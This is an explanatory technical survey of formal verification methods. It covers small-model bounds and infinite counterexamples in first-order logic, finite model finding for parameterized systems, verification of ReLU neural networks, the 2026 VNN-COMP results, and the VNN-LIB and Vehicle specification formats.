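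Checking whether a formula belongs to Nelson and colleagues' class takes time proportional to the formula's length. Computing the bound takes at most cubic time, although the bound may be exponential in the length of the formula. Nelson and colleagues provide a program that reads Alloy specifications and computes a sufficient scope where it can. They also built the method into Margrave, a tool that analyses firewall and access-control policies. *Toward a More Complete Alloy* (Nelson, Dougherty and colleagues, 2012) argues that a model finder should compute the scope itself whenever possible.

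Momtahan's earlier *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* uses a different property of specifications. It aims to rely less on the hypothesis that most bugs show up in small scopes by computing a threshold size for some types. If no counterexample exists at the threshold, none exists at all. The theorem applies to data-independent types, which *Towards a small model theorem for data independent systems in Alloy* defines as types whose values the system only inputs, outputs, assigns and compares for equality. For example, if warehouse robots only copy parcel labels and check whether they are equal, a few distinct labels can stand in for millions. But the theorem bounds only one type at a time, given the user's limits on the others. Nelson and colleagues also find its conditions rather severe, since it usually doesn't allow an existential quantifier inside more than one universal quantifier.

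### What Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out

No method of this kind can work for all formulas. In 1950, Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order formula, whether some finite structure satisfies it. His proof turns each computer program into a formula. The finite structures that satisfy the formula are complete records of a run that halts, with elements standing for time steps and memory cells. Such a structure exists exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

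A search through sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on eventually finds a finite structure that satisfies a formula, if one exists. If another procedure could confirm every case where none exists, running the two side by side would decide whether any given formula has such a structure. Trakhtenbrot showed that no procedure can decide this, so no general procedure can certify that a specification has no finite counterexample. For the same reason, no computable small-model bound is correct for all of first-order logic, because searching up to the bound would also decide whether such a structure exists.

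Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof only for sentences that are true in all structures, including infinite ones. A sentence that is true in every finite structure may be false in an infinite one, and then it has no proof.

### A fleet that deadlocks only if it is infinite

Consider a fleet of robots with strictly ordered priorities. Write x < y for "y has higher priority than x" and M(x) for "x moves". A robot stands still only if it yields to some robot of higher priority:

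- ∀x: ¬(x < x)
- ∀x ∀y ∀z: x < y ∧ y < z ⇒ x < z
- ∀x: M(x) ∨ ∃y: x < y

The claim is that some robot moves, ∃x: M(x). Under its negation, no robot moves, so by the third rule every robot yields to another with higher priority.

This cannot happen in a finite fleet. Start with any robot, move to a robot it yields to, and keep repeating this step. The priority rises each time, so by the first two rules we never return to a robot we have already visited. In a fleet of n robots, this chain of robots therefore ends after at most n of them. The last one has no robot to yield to, so it moves.

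In an infinite fleet numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where higher numbers have higher priority and each robot yields to the next, all three rules hold but no robot moves. The claim is true of every fleet anyone could build, but because of this infinite structure, neither a theorem prover nor a finite model finder can confirm it, as at the junction with the transitivity rule.

Adding the rule "the fleet is finite" would solve the problem, but no first-order sentence is true in exactly the finite structures. What an engineer can add is a consequence of finiteness, such as the existence of a robot with top priority:

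∃t ∀y: ¬(t < y).

By the third rule, t either moves or yields to a robot of higher priority. No robot has higher priority than t, so t moves.

The infinite fleet is a spurious counterexample. Feldman and colleagues report that when the formulas contain no built-in arithmetic, infinite counterexamples usually don't indicate a real violation. But they can be real when the domain is actually infinite, as with time. Suppose two requests reach a delivery robot at every step, and the robot always serves the newest one. The specification requires the robot to eventually serve every request. At the first step, requests 1 and 2 arrive and the robot serves 2; at the next, 3 and 4 arrive and it serves 4. Request 1 waits forever. The backlog grows by one at every step, so the run never repeats a state, and no finite structure can represent it. Yet the fault is real, and serving the oldest request first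 would fix it, even though the backlog would grow just as fast. An engineer therefore needs to see an infinite counterexample before deciding whether to add a missing rule or repair the controller.

### Writing down an infinite counterexample

Ordinary solvers cannot show an infinite counterexample. *Experiments on Infinite Model Finding in SMT Solving* (2023) found that state-of-the-art SMT solvers fail even on very small problems that only infinite structures satisfy. Many infinite counterexamples repeat a simple pattern, so Elad, Padon and Shoham capture them in a finite description, which they call a symbolic structure. It has finitely many nodes, and each node stands for either a single element or a set of integers. Formulas of linear integer arithmetic (addition and comparison, but no multiplication of variables) define the relations and functions.

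The infinite fleet needs only one node, which stands for all integers x ≥ 0. The relation x < y has its usual meaning for integers, the robot that x yields to is x + 1, and M is false everywhere. To check this description, a program replaces each symbol in the rules with its definition. The third rule, for example, becomes the statement that every integer x ≥ 0 has a larger integer. Linear integer arithmetic is decidable, even with quantifiers, so a solver can always determine whether the resulting statements are true.

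Elad and colleagues explain the method with the Echo Machine, a simplified relative of Paxos, a protocol by which several computers agree on a value. In the start round, the machine reads a value and echoes it. In a later round, it may echo any value it echoed in an earlier round. The specification requires all echoed values to be the same. To prove it, one looks for an inductive invariant, a property that holds at the beginning, that every step preserves, and that implies the specification. A natural candidate adds to the specification that every value echoed after the start round was also echoed in some earlier round. Tracing a value back from round to round should then lead to the start round.

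With infinitely many rounds, the candidate property may not be enough to guarantee the specification. Suppose that the rounds after the start form an endless descending sequence, so that each of them has another between it and the start. The machine has echoed the value v₁ in all of these rounds and nothing in the start round. Every echo has an earlier one, so the candidate property holds. Now the machine reads a different value v₀ in the start round and echoes it, which violates the specification. The symbolic structure for this has four nodes: one for each of the two values, one for the start round, and one for all the other rounds, represented by the integers x ≤ 0. The round before x is x − 1. A reader can see from this description that the proof needs a rule that each echoed value has an earliest round. With that rule added, existing solvers complete the proof.

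Their tool FEST finds such descriptions automatically. It fixes a number of nodes and a short list of allowed definitions, such as x + 1, x − 1 and x₁ < x₂, then encodes all combinations in one arithmetic formula and gives it to an SMT solver. If the formula has no solution, FEST tries more nodes. It found infinite counterexamples for all 21 problems in the evaluation, while Z3, cvc5 and the theorem prover Vampire solved none of them within ten minutes. Sixteen problems took FEST less than two seconds each, and the other five, all variants of Paxos, took between 13 and 133 seconds. These are good results, but Elad and colleagues chose the problems because infinite counterexamples were likely. They obtained most of the linked-list problems by removing rules that other researchers had added to exclude such counterexamples.

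For one class of formulas, the search can also prove that no counterexample exists. The class extends the many-sorted version of EPR by allowing one sort with a linear order to have functions from the sort to itself, within certain limits. The fleet can be described in this class if any two robots are comparable in priority and a function gives the robot that each one yields to. Every satisfiable formula in the class has a satisfying symbolic structure with a bounded number of nodes, so if the search finds none up to the bound, the formula is unsatisfiable. This bound is like a small-model bound, but it limits the size of the structure's description rather than the size of the structure itself.

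No such search can succeed for every satisfiable formula, because combining it with a complete theorem prover would decide satisfiability for all of first-order logic, which is undecidable. A single set of integers per node cannot capture some simple patterns, such as an infinite sequence of infinite sequences. Elad and colleagues sketch an extension to pairs of integers that covers this case. Elad and Shoham allow the descriptions to be based on theories other than integer arithmetic. For example, a theory of strings lets them describe infinite trees. They also prove that several further classes of formulas are decidable.

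*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Elad, Murali and Shoham, 2025) uses symbolic structures to help explain why a common method of verifying programs with linked data structures fails on specifications that are true of the structures the programmer intends. The method also considers unintended structures, and one of these, usually infinite, can make the specification false. The paper's tool found such counterexamples for many of the more than 700 problems tested.

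Another way to write down an infinite counterexample is to extract it from a theorem prover's failed proof attempt. If a complete prover derives every consequence it can without reaching a contradiction, a counterexample must exist, but the prover doesn't display it. Janota, Rawson and Schulz (2026), in *Case Study*, extract one for problems that consist only of equations by treating the derived equations as rules for simplifying terms. The structure's elements are all the terms one can write, and two terms count as equal if they simplify to the same result.

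Janota and colleagues took their problems from the Equational Theories Project, which settled about 22 million possible implications between algebraic laws. For 304 false implications, the search for a finite counterexample had failed, and the only evidence that they were false was that there were no more consequences to derive. For 261 of these, independent tools certified the extracted simplification rules. A program called Infinox had shown that 196 of the 304 have no finite counterexample. Trakhtenbrot's theorem therefore does not stop a tool from succeeding on many individual formulas. The other 108 may have finite counterexamples that are too large to find. Janota and colleagues note that finite searches usually become impractical above about 20 elements, and that a large finite counterexample can be harder to find than an infinite one.

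### Limiting the depth of the instances

Feldman and colleagues offer a less demanding way to get some information from a failed proof. A solver that instantiates quantified rules may run forever if functions keep producing new terms. Their method, bounded quantifier instantiation, limits terms to a chosen depth of nested functions. Only finitely many terms fit within that limit, so the solver always stops.

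In the fleet, let a be a robot and let g(x) be the robot that x yields to. The term a has depth 0, g(a) has depth 1 and g(g(a)) has depth 2. With terms up to depth 1, the solver has to satisfy a < g(a) and g(a) < g(g(a)). It returns three robots in order of priority, and nothing yet requires the top one to yield to another. It returns four robots at depth 2 and five at depth 3. These chains are not counterexamples, because the top robot breaks the rule. But an engineer who sees the chain grow with each increase in depth can guess that the full counterexample is infinite and that a rule about a top robot is missing. Feldman and colleagues report that partial structures like these helped them find and fix an error during one of their own verification attempts.

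If the chosen instances contradict each other, the specification is proven for structures of every size. Depth 0 is enough for EPR formulas, since they contain no functions. For other formulas, a given depth may be too small to prove a true specification. Feldman and colleagues show that depth 1 often suffices for invariants of the form "for all … there exists …", such as the requirement that every reply from a server answers some client's request. Engineers had previously handled many of these invariants by rewriting the program by hand so that a purely universal invariant was enough. Wherever a typical rewriting of this kind works, instances of depth 1 also prove the original program correct. The researchers' prototype verified several distributed protocols and linked-list programs this way.

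### One finite structure that proves safety for every size

So far, finding a structure has meant finding a fault. *Finite Model Finding for Parameterized Verification* (Lisitsa, 2010) instead uses a finite structure to prove that a system is safe, whatever the number of its components. The idea comes from research on cryptographic protocols. Lisitsa writes logical rules that imply, for every state the system can reach, that the state is reachable. If the rules do not imply that an unsafe state is reachable, the system never reaches one. To show that they do not imply this, it is enough to find a structure in which all the rules are true and "some unsafe state is reachable" is false.

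A small example shows how one structure can cover all sizes. Robots stand in a row, and a robot may enter a narrow aisle only while it holds a token. Initially, exactly one robot has the token, and a robot can pass it to the neighbour on its right. Write t for a robot with a token, n for a robot without one, e for the empty row, and x * y for row x followed by row y. N(x) means that nobody in row x has a token, and R(x) means that row x is reachable. The rules are:

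- (x * y) * z = x * (y * z), and e * x = x * e = x
- N(e), and N(x) ⇒ N(x * n)
- N(x) ∧ N(y) ⇒ R(x * t * y)
- R(x * t * n * y) ⇒ R(x * n * t * y)

All variables are universally quantified. The third line describes the starting rows and the fourth describes passing the token. A row is unsafe if it contains two tokens, so we look for a structure in which the rules hold and R(x * t * y * t * z) is false for all x, y and z.

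The three elements 0, 1 and 2 are enough, where 2 stands for "two or more". Let e and n be 0 and t be 1, and let * be addition, except that any sum above 2 counts as 2. N is true only of 0, and R is true of 0 and 1. Passing the token doesn't change the sum, so the fourth line holds. Any row with two tokens has the value 2, for which R is false. This proves that no row of any length ever contains two tokens. Each element represents infinitely many rows that the proof doesn't need to tell apart, rather than a robot.

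Lisitsa's main example is a protocol that keeps two processes from using a resource at the same time. Any number of processes stand in a row, and each is green, black, blue or red. All start green, and red means that a process is using the resource. A green process may turn black if all the others are green or black. A black process may turn blue or return to green, and a blue one may turn red if every process to its left is green. A red process turns black when it has finished. Each transition becomes a rule like those for the token. For the step from blue to red, it is

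R(x * blue * y) ∧ G(x) ⇒ R(x * red * y),

where G(x) means that all processes in x are green. The protocol is safe if no reachable row contains two red processes. Lisitsa gave the rules and the negated unsafe condition to Mace4, a finite model finder, which found a suitable structure in 0.03 seconds. That one structure proves the protocol safe for every number of processes.

The argument only requires that every reachable state be provably reachable. If the rules also imply that some unreachable state is reachable, the search may fail to find a structure for a safe system, but it will never lead us to conclude that an unsafe system is safe.

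The method can fail on a safe system, because every suitable structure may be infinite. Lisitsa therefore compares it with an established method for rows of finite-state processes. The established method simplifies the system by allowing processes to disappear before each step, which can only add reachable rows. It then begins with the set of unsafe rows and repeatedly adds every row that can lead to one already in the set. This always ends after finitely many rounds. If the final set contains no starting row, the system is safe.

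Lisitsa proves that whenever the established method shows a system to be safe, a finite structure exists, and a complete finite model finder will eventually find it. The final set is a regular language, so a finite-state machine can recognise it by reading each row from left to right. By a standard theorem, such a set corresponds to a finite algebra with an associative operation and a unit. Each row has a value in the algebra that determines whether the row belongs to the set. This algebra becomes the domain of the structure, with R true of exactly the values of rows outside the set. In the token example, the set contains the rows with at least two tokens, and the algebra has the elements 0, 1 and 2.

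This result is called relative completeness because it guarantees success only where another method succeeds. Lisitsa extends it to regular model checking, a more general technique that represents sets of states by regular languages. *Finite countermodels for safety verification of parameterized tree systems* (Lisitsa, 2011) proves the corresponding result for processes arranged in a tree. In one example, a token travels up and down a binary tree of any size, and Mace4 again needed 0.03 seconds. For finite-state processes that communicate over channels that may lose messages, the guarantee doesn't depend on another method. Lisitsa's *Reachability as Derivability, Finite Countermodels and Verification* shows that running a model finder and a theorem prover side by side always settles whether such a system is safe.

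## Searching all real-valued inputs of a neural network

Although a network with real-valued inputs has no small domain to search, many networks consist of finitely many linear pieces, and a solver can check each piece as a whole. The pieces come from the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that these networks apply at their hidden units:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

A unit is active if its input z is at least 0, and it then outputs z. If z is negative, the unit is inactive and outputs 0. Everything else in such a network is multiplication by fixed weights and addition, so once we know which units are active, the output is a linear function of the input.

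### A fault between the grid points

Suppose a small network takes a reading x between 0 and 10 and returns a command u:

t(x) = ReLU(x − 3) − 2·ReLU(x − 3.5) + ReLU(x − 4)

u(x) = 1 − 4·t(x)

The specification is that u is never negative. A tester who tries the eleven readings 0, 1, 2, …, 10 gets u = 1 every time. But u(3.5) = −1, and u is negative between 3.25 and 3.75. The tester misses this because the function t is 0 except for a narrow tent between 3 and 4, where there are no whole numbers.

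A finer grid would catch this fault, but another network could have a narrower tent. We can use grid points to prove something about the readings between them only if we know how fast the output can change. Here u changes by at most 4 per unit of x, so the value 1 at x = 3 guarantees that u is not negative up to 3.25, and the value 1 at x = 4 guarantees the same from 3.75 onwards. The specification fails exactly in the gap between 3.25 and 3.75. The number of points needed to close such gaps grows quickly with the number of inputs. A grid with 100 values for each of the five inputs of ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system, has 10 billion points.

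The linear pieces cover all the readings. Three units have eight on/off patterns, and four of them are possible:

| Readings | Active units | u | Where u is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | none | 1 | nowhere |
| 3 to 3.5 | first | 13 − 4x | above 3.25 |
| 3.5 to 4 | first and second | 4x − 15 | below 3.75 |
| 4 to 10 | all three | 1 | nowhere |

No input can produce the other four patterns. For example, for the second unit to be active while the first is inactive, x would have to be both at least 3.5 and below 3. A linear solver, which finds solutions to linear equations and inequalities or shows that there are none, can check each of the eight patterns.

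### Splitting cases only when necessary

Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns. For 300 ReLUs that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many for a verifier to check one by one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents an SMT solver that postpones the choice between active and inactive for as long as possible.

Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, b for its input and f for its output, and at first ignores the requirement that f = ReLU(b). The remaining constraints are linear, so the simplex method can solve them. Reluplex then repairs the ReLUs that the solution violates. In the example, the solver might begin with x = 0, f₁ = 0.5 and f₂ = f₃ = 0, which gives u = −1. This violates the first ReLU, because b₁ is −3 and f₁ should be 0. The solver can repair this by raising b₁ to 0.5, which moves x to 3.5. Now b₂ is 0 and b₃ is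 −0.5, so f₂ and f₃ are also correct, and the solver has found a counterexample without splitting any ReLU into cases.

When repairs fail, Reluplex splits on one ReLU. It first assumes that the unit is active, and if this leads to a contradiction, it backtracks and assumes that the unit is inactive. Many ReLUs never needed splitting in the experiments of Katz and colleagues, who proved several properties of 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLUs each. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units.

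Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, also combines a linear solver with case splitting. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes the general scheme. The verifier first solves the linear constraints alone. If they have no solution, the specification holds, and if the solution satisfies every ReLU constraint, it is a counterexample. Otherwise the verifier splits on one ReLU and repeats the procedure for both cases. The resulting tree can grow exponentially, so verifiers also compute bounds that show in advance which units are always active or always inactive. For instance, if x ranges only from 5 to 10, all three units in the example are always active and no split is needed.

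### Bounds first, then branches

Today's leading verifiers rely mainly on such bounds and split when the bounds are too loose. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes the standard ways of computing them. The weaker specification u ≥ −1, which is true of the example, illustrates how the bounds work.

Interval bound propagation passes ranges through the network. For x between 0 and 10, the three ReLUs return values in [0, 7], [0, 6.5] and [0, 6], so t is at most 7 − 0 + 6 = 13, and u is at least −51. This bound is correct but useless because it combines the largest outputs of the first and third units with the smallest output of the second, and no single reading produces all three.

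A method called CROWN avoids some of this looseness by expressing its bounds in terms of x. It encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. If the unit's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number h, the upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (h, h), and the lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example, the first unit is at most 0.7x, the third is at most 0.6x, and the second is at least α(x − 3.5), which gives

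t ≤ 1.3x − 2α(x − 3.5).

With α = 0, the right-hand side is largest at x = 10, where it is 13, so u ≥ −51 as before. With α = 1, it is largest at x = 0, where it is 7, so u ≥ −27. With α = 0.65, the terms in x cancel and leave t ≤ 4.55, so u ≥ −17.2. All three bounds are valid, and the last is the best this method can give here. An extension called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by adjusting them step by step for all the undecided units.

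Since −17.2 is still far below −1, the verifier has to branch. It splits on the second unit:

- If the second unit is inactive, x is at most 3.5 and the third unit is inactive too. Only the first is undecided. Its input now ranges from −3 to 0.5, so its upper line is x/7, which is at most 0.5. Therefore u ≥ −1.
- If the second unit is active, x is at least 3.5 and the first unit is active too. Only the third is undecided, and its upper line is (12/13)(x − 3.5). So t is at most 4 − x + (12/13)(x − 3.5). This is largest at x = 3.5, where it is 0.5, and again u ≥ −1.

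One split proved the specification for every real number from 0 to 10. This method is called branch and bound. The verifier discards each case that its bounds settle and splits the others further. Graphics processors can compute the bounds for many cases at once. A verifier can also split the range of an input instead of a unit, which works better for ACAS Xu, with its five inputs, than for a network that takes an image with thousands of pixels.

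Most verifiers first try a quick search for a counterexample, in case the specification is false. They commonly use projected gradient descent, which changes the input in small steps that push the output towards a violation, while keeping the input within its allowed range. In the example, this search fails from most starting points and succeeds only if it starts between 3 and 4. At x = 7, for instance, the output is flat, so the slope gives no direction.

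### Why some networks remain hard

No known method is fast on every network. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input for which the input and output satisfy given linear constraints. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if, in addition, every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time.

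In network verification, a list of the active ReLUs is enough evidence that a violating input exists, because it leaves a linear problem solvable in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues had proposed the violating input itself as evidence, but they had not shown that one can always be written with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange supplied the missing argument. They also note that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded, because the number of activation patterns to try is then bounded too.

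To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, they translate 3-SAT into it. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. The network gets one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. It computes "not x" as 1 − x, and a clause with the values a, b and c as

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c).

This is 0 if all three values are 0, and 1 if at least one is 1. The network adds up the results, and the output constraint requires the sum to equal the number of clauses.

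Because the inputs are real numbers, three values of 1/3 would also satisfy a clause. To rule this out, the network computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for each input x, where ε is a small positive number. The result is ε when x is 0 or 1 and smaller for everything in between, so requiring it to equal ε restricts each input to 0 or 1. A polynomial-time verifier would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

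It remains open whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms, so this result does not prove that every verifier must be slow on some networks.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and even networks built from 3-SAT formulas can be solved in practice. One benchmark in the 2026 verification competition consists of 100 such networks, with up to 100 variables each, and four tools solved them all.

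### Curved functions and approximate answers

Some networks use smooth functions such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, in place of ReLUs. Environment models often contain curves too, such as the sine and cosine of a car's heading. No finite set of linear pieces describes these functions exactly, but straight lines above and below a curve still give valid bounds, which are tighter over a shorter range. When the range is halved, the largest gap between a smooth curve and the straight line joining its ends shrinks to roughly a quarter of its size. Branch and bound therefore still works on many such problems, but it splits ranges of values as well as active and inactive cases.

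However, the splitting may never end. Take the specification x² − 2x + 1 ≥ 0 for x between 0 and 2. The left-hand side is (x − 1)², so the specification is true, with equality at x = 1. On the range from 1 − w to 1 + w, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of w² − 4w, which is negative however small w becomes, so some range around 1 always remains undecided. For a ReLU network, the search over activation patterns does end, because there are finitely many of them and a linear solver can settle each one exactly.

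Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke proposed a way around this in 2012, called δ-complete solving, and the solver dReal implements it. The user gives every variable a bounded range and chooses a small positive number δ. The solver then returns one of two answers:

- "Unsat" means that the formula has no solution.
- "δ-sat" means that the formula has a solution if each constraint is loosened by δ.

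Let δ be 0.001, and let the specification be x² − 2x + 1 ≥ 0. Its negation is x² − 2x + 1 < 0, and the loosened negation is x² − 2x + 1 < 0.001, which is true near x = 1. The solver may therefore return "δ-sat" even though the specification holds. If the specification requires only x² − 2x + 1 ≥ −0.01, the loosened negation is x² − 2x + 1 < −0.009, which has no solution, so the solver has to return "unsat".

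An "unsat" answer is a proof, while "δ-sat" may be a false alarm. A controller that satisfies its specification with a margin larger than δ never causes a false alarm. dReal is guaranteed to finish, but it can take a long time because it narrows and splits boxes of values, and the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

### The 2026 competition

The annual competition for network verifiers, VNN-COMP, is a good measure of what the tools can do. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 edition had 3,618 instances, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Thirteen tools competed in the regular track, which had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks and a maximum score of 2,400. The table shows the top five and a deliberately simple tool included as a baseline.

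| Tool | Score | Proven | Violated | Wrong answer or missing counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| SuperSimple (ninth) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the instances. It had also won the year before, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report. Ladner and colleagues observe that the best tools in both years combined bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound.

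SuperSimple runs projected gradient descent and then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, without branching. On ACAS Xu it found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but only 54 of the 139 proofs, so branching matters most when the specification is true. On a benchmark whose designers hid counterexamples from gradient descent, SuperSimple found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. It combines most known techniques with a branch-and-bound solver that they describe as "maybe new". It finished within 3% of a tool based on years of research, and the organisers marked none of its answers as wrong. AI agents can evidently build competitive verifiers quickly. Fewer people may have read the code of such verifiers closely, so independent checks of their answers are more important.

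Several benchmarks involve controllers:

| Benchmark | Instances | Proven | Violated | Tools that solved every instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT |
| Aircraft taxiing | 60 | 59 | 1 | nine tools |
| Quadrotor stability | 80 | 68 | 12 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 12 | 6 | 6 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT |

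The ACAS Xu properties originally took from seconds to days each to check, and some runs never finished. In 2026 the limit was 116 seconds per instance. These networks are small, with about 13,000 parameters for ACAS Xu and 275 for the quadrotor. The taxiing controller works from camera images, but the benchmark puts an image-generating network in front of it, so the verifier searches only four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading error and two numbers that stand for changes in the surroundings. A proof covers only the images this generator can produce. The quadrotor benchmark replaces the equations of flight with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so its proofs apply to the real aircraft only as far as that approximation is accurate.

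The competition mostly tests networks on their own. ARCH-COMP, a separate competition, has a category for networks in a closed loop, and Sasaki and colleagues describe the two competitions as complementary.

A network's parameter count poorly predicts how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, most of them in under 30 seconds, though the last three took about 18 minutes each. On much smaller image classifiers trained to be robust, it settled only 38 of 60 instances, though the benchmark's designer had chosen these partly for their difficulty. The number of undecided ReLUs matters more. ReluSplitter rewrites a network to compute the same function with more undecided ReLUs, which makes the specification harder to verify.

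### Real numbers in the proof, rounded numbers in the vehicle

The proofs described so far assume exact real arithmetic. Szász and colleagues showed that rounding can make a deployed network behave differently from the network the verifier analysed. The verifier's own arithmetic can also introduce errors. LeCates and Wu say that their tool, like other state-of-the-art verifiers, computes its bounds in floating point, so its guarantees hold only "modulo floating-point rounding". PyRAT is designed to account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

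A margin helps with both problems. The proof of u ≥ −1 in the example has no margin, because u is exactly −1 at x = 3.5. A deployed version that rounds this value down by one part in ten million violates the specification. If an engineer can show that rounding changes u by at most 0.001, then a proof of u ≥ −1 + 0.001 for the exact network would guarantee u ≥ −1 for the deployed one. No such proof exists for the example network, so the engineer would have to change the network or accept a slightly weaker specification.

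Another approach is to verify the code that will run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents a benchmark of 912 verification problems in plain C, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, and evaluates eight general software verifiers on it. These tools can analyze the network's floating-point operations directly.

Rounding also affects counterexamples, so in 2026 the competition began requiring them to satisfy the input constraints exactly. Suppose x may range only from 0 to 3.25 in the example. Then u ≥ 0 for every allowed x, with u = 0 at x = 3.25. If the judges allowed an input error of 0.0001, a tool could submit x = 3.2501, where u is −0.0004, and get credit for refuting a true specification.

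The small tolerance on outputs remains, because different software can compute slightly different outputs for the same input. One tool could therefore still earn points for submitting x = 3.25 and another for proving the specification. This seems to have happened in a benchmark on adaptive cruise control with 50 instances. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to more than 50, at least one instance counted as both proven and violated. The organisers evaluate every counterexample with the same software version, which makes their verdicts reproducible, but they acknowledge that a borderline case might get a different verdict in another setup.

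Wrong proofs are harder to catch than wrong counterexamples. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of a vision transformer benchmark, typically in about a second, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. The benchmark's designers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers, because they removed most instances with known counterexamples. If some of ACT's proofs were wrong, the scoring would probably not have shown it. On another benchmark, where eight instances had known counterexamples, the organisers penalised seven of ACT's answers.

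A verifier can make its proofs checkable by recording how it ruled out each case. For a linear case, Isac and colleagues use the Farkas lemma, which says that if linear constraints have no common solution, one can multiply them by suitable numbers and add them to get an obvious contradiction. In the example with only the first unit active, u = 13 − 4x and x ≤ 3.5. A violation of u ≥ −1 would require u < −1. Multiplying x ≤ 3.5 by 4 gives 4x ≤ 14, so u ≥ 13 − 14 = −1, which contradicts u < −1. The verifier only has to record the multiplier 4, and a small, separate program can check the calculation with exact fractions.

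A complete proof contains such multipliers for every case in the search tree, along with the bounds that the verifier derived. These proofs can become extremely large. Isac and colleagues removed steps that the conclusion did not need, which reduced proof size by 37% to 82% on average, depending on the benchmark, and added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built an independent checker for the proofs that Marabou produces. The competition does not yet require proofs for "unsatisfiable" answers, but Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

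## Turning a quantified specification into queries a verifier accepts

Engineers state requirements in metres and seconds, with as many quantifiers as they need. A network verifier takes only a fixed, finite list of real variables, the network's inputs and outputs, and searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints. In logical terms, a query is a single block of "there exists" quantifiers followed by a formula without quantifiers. Someone has to translate the requirement into this form, and a mistake in the translation can lead the verifier to correctly prove a statement that differs from the requirement.

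### VNN-LIB, the common query format

Most verifiers read queries in VNN-LIB, the format used at VNN-COMP. A query describes a counterexample, and a separate file contains the network, usually in ONNX format. In VNN-LIB 1.0, X0, X1 and so on stand for the network's inputs, and Y0, Y1 and so on for its outputs. ACAS Xu, for example, issues the advisory with the lowest score. To check that it never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is ahead and closing in, the query limits the five inputs to that situation and adds Y0 ≤ Y1, Y0 ≤ Y2, Y0 ≤ Y3 and Y0 ≤ Y4, where Y0 is the score for "clear of conflict". If no input satisfies all these constraints, the property holds.

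Cordeiro and colleagues point out that users of VNN-LIB 1.0 have to negate "for all" statements by hand, and that a robustness requirement for an image takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 also allows only one network, applied once. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, add that version 1.0 had no official grammar, so tools accepted incompatible variants, and that it had no way to specify whether the numbers are exact reals or floating-point numbers.

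Benchmark designers often worked around these limits by changing the network. In one aircraft taxiing benchmark, the allowed output depends on the input, so the designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output. In a power grid benchmark, they moved sines and cosines into the network because VNN-LIB could not express them.

Version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB standard came out in December 2025. The features Daggitt (2025) lists in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* include multiple networks, multiple inputs and outputs, access to hidden layers, and explicit types. A query can also apply the same network twice by declaring one network equal to another. Ladner and colleagues count nonlinear operations among the additions, but Roy and colleagues say the arithmetic operations are unchanged. The 2.0 grammar allows multiplying two variables but has no sine or cosine.

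The constraints in version 2.0 still contain no quantifiers.

### What the Vehicle compiler does with each quantifier

Vehicle is a specification language with quantifiers, and its compiler produces VNN-LIB queries. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, apply it to the car in a crosswind. To prove that the car stays on the road, they need the network π to satisfy

∀x ∀y: |x| ≤ 3.25 ∧ |y| ≤ 3.25 ⇒ |π(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25,

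where x and y are the current and previous sensor readings, in metres from the middle of the road. But the network doesn't receive metres. Other software first rescales each reading from the range −4 to 4 to the range 0 to 1. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the difficulty of connecting a proof about metres with a proof about such rescaled numbers.

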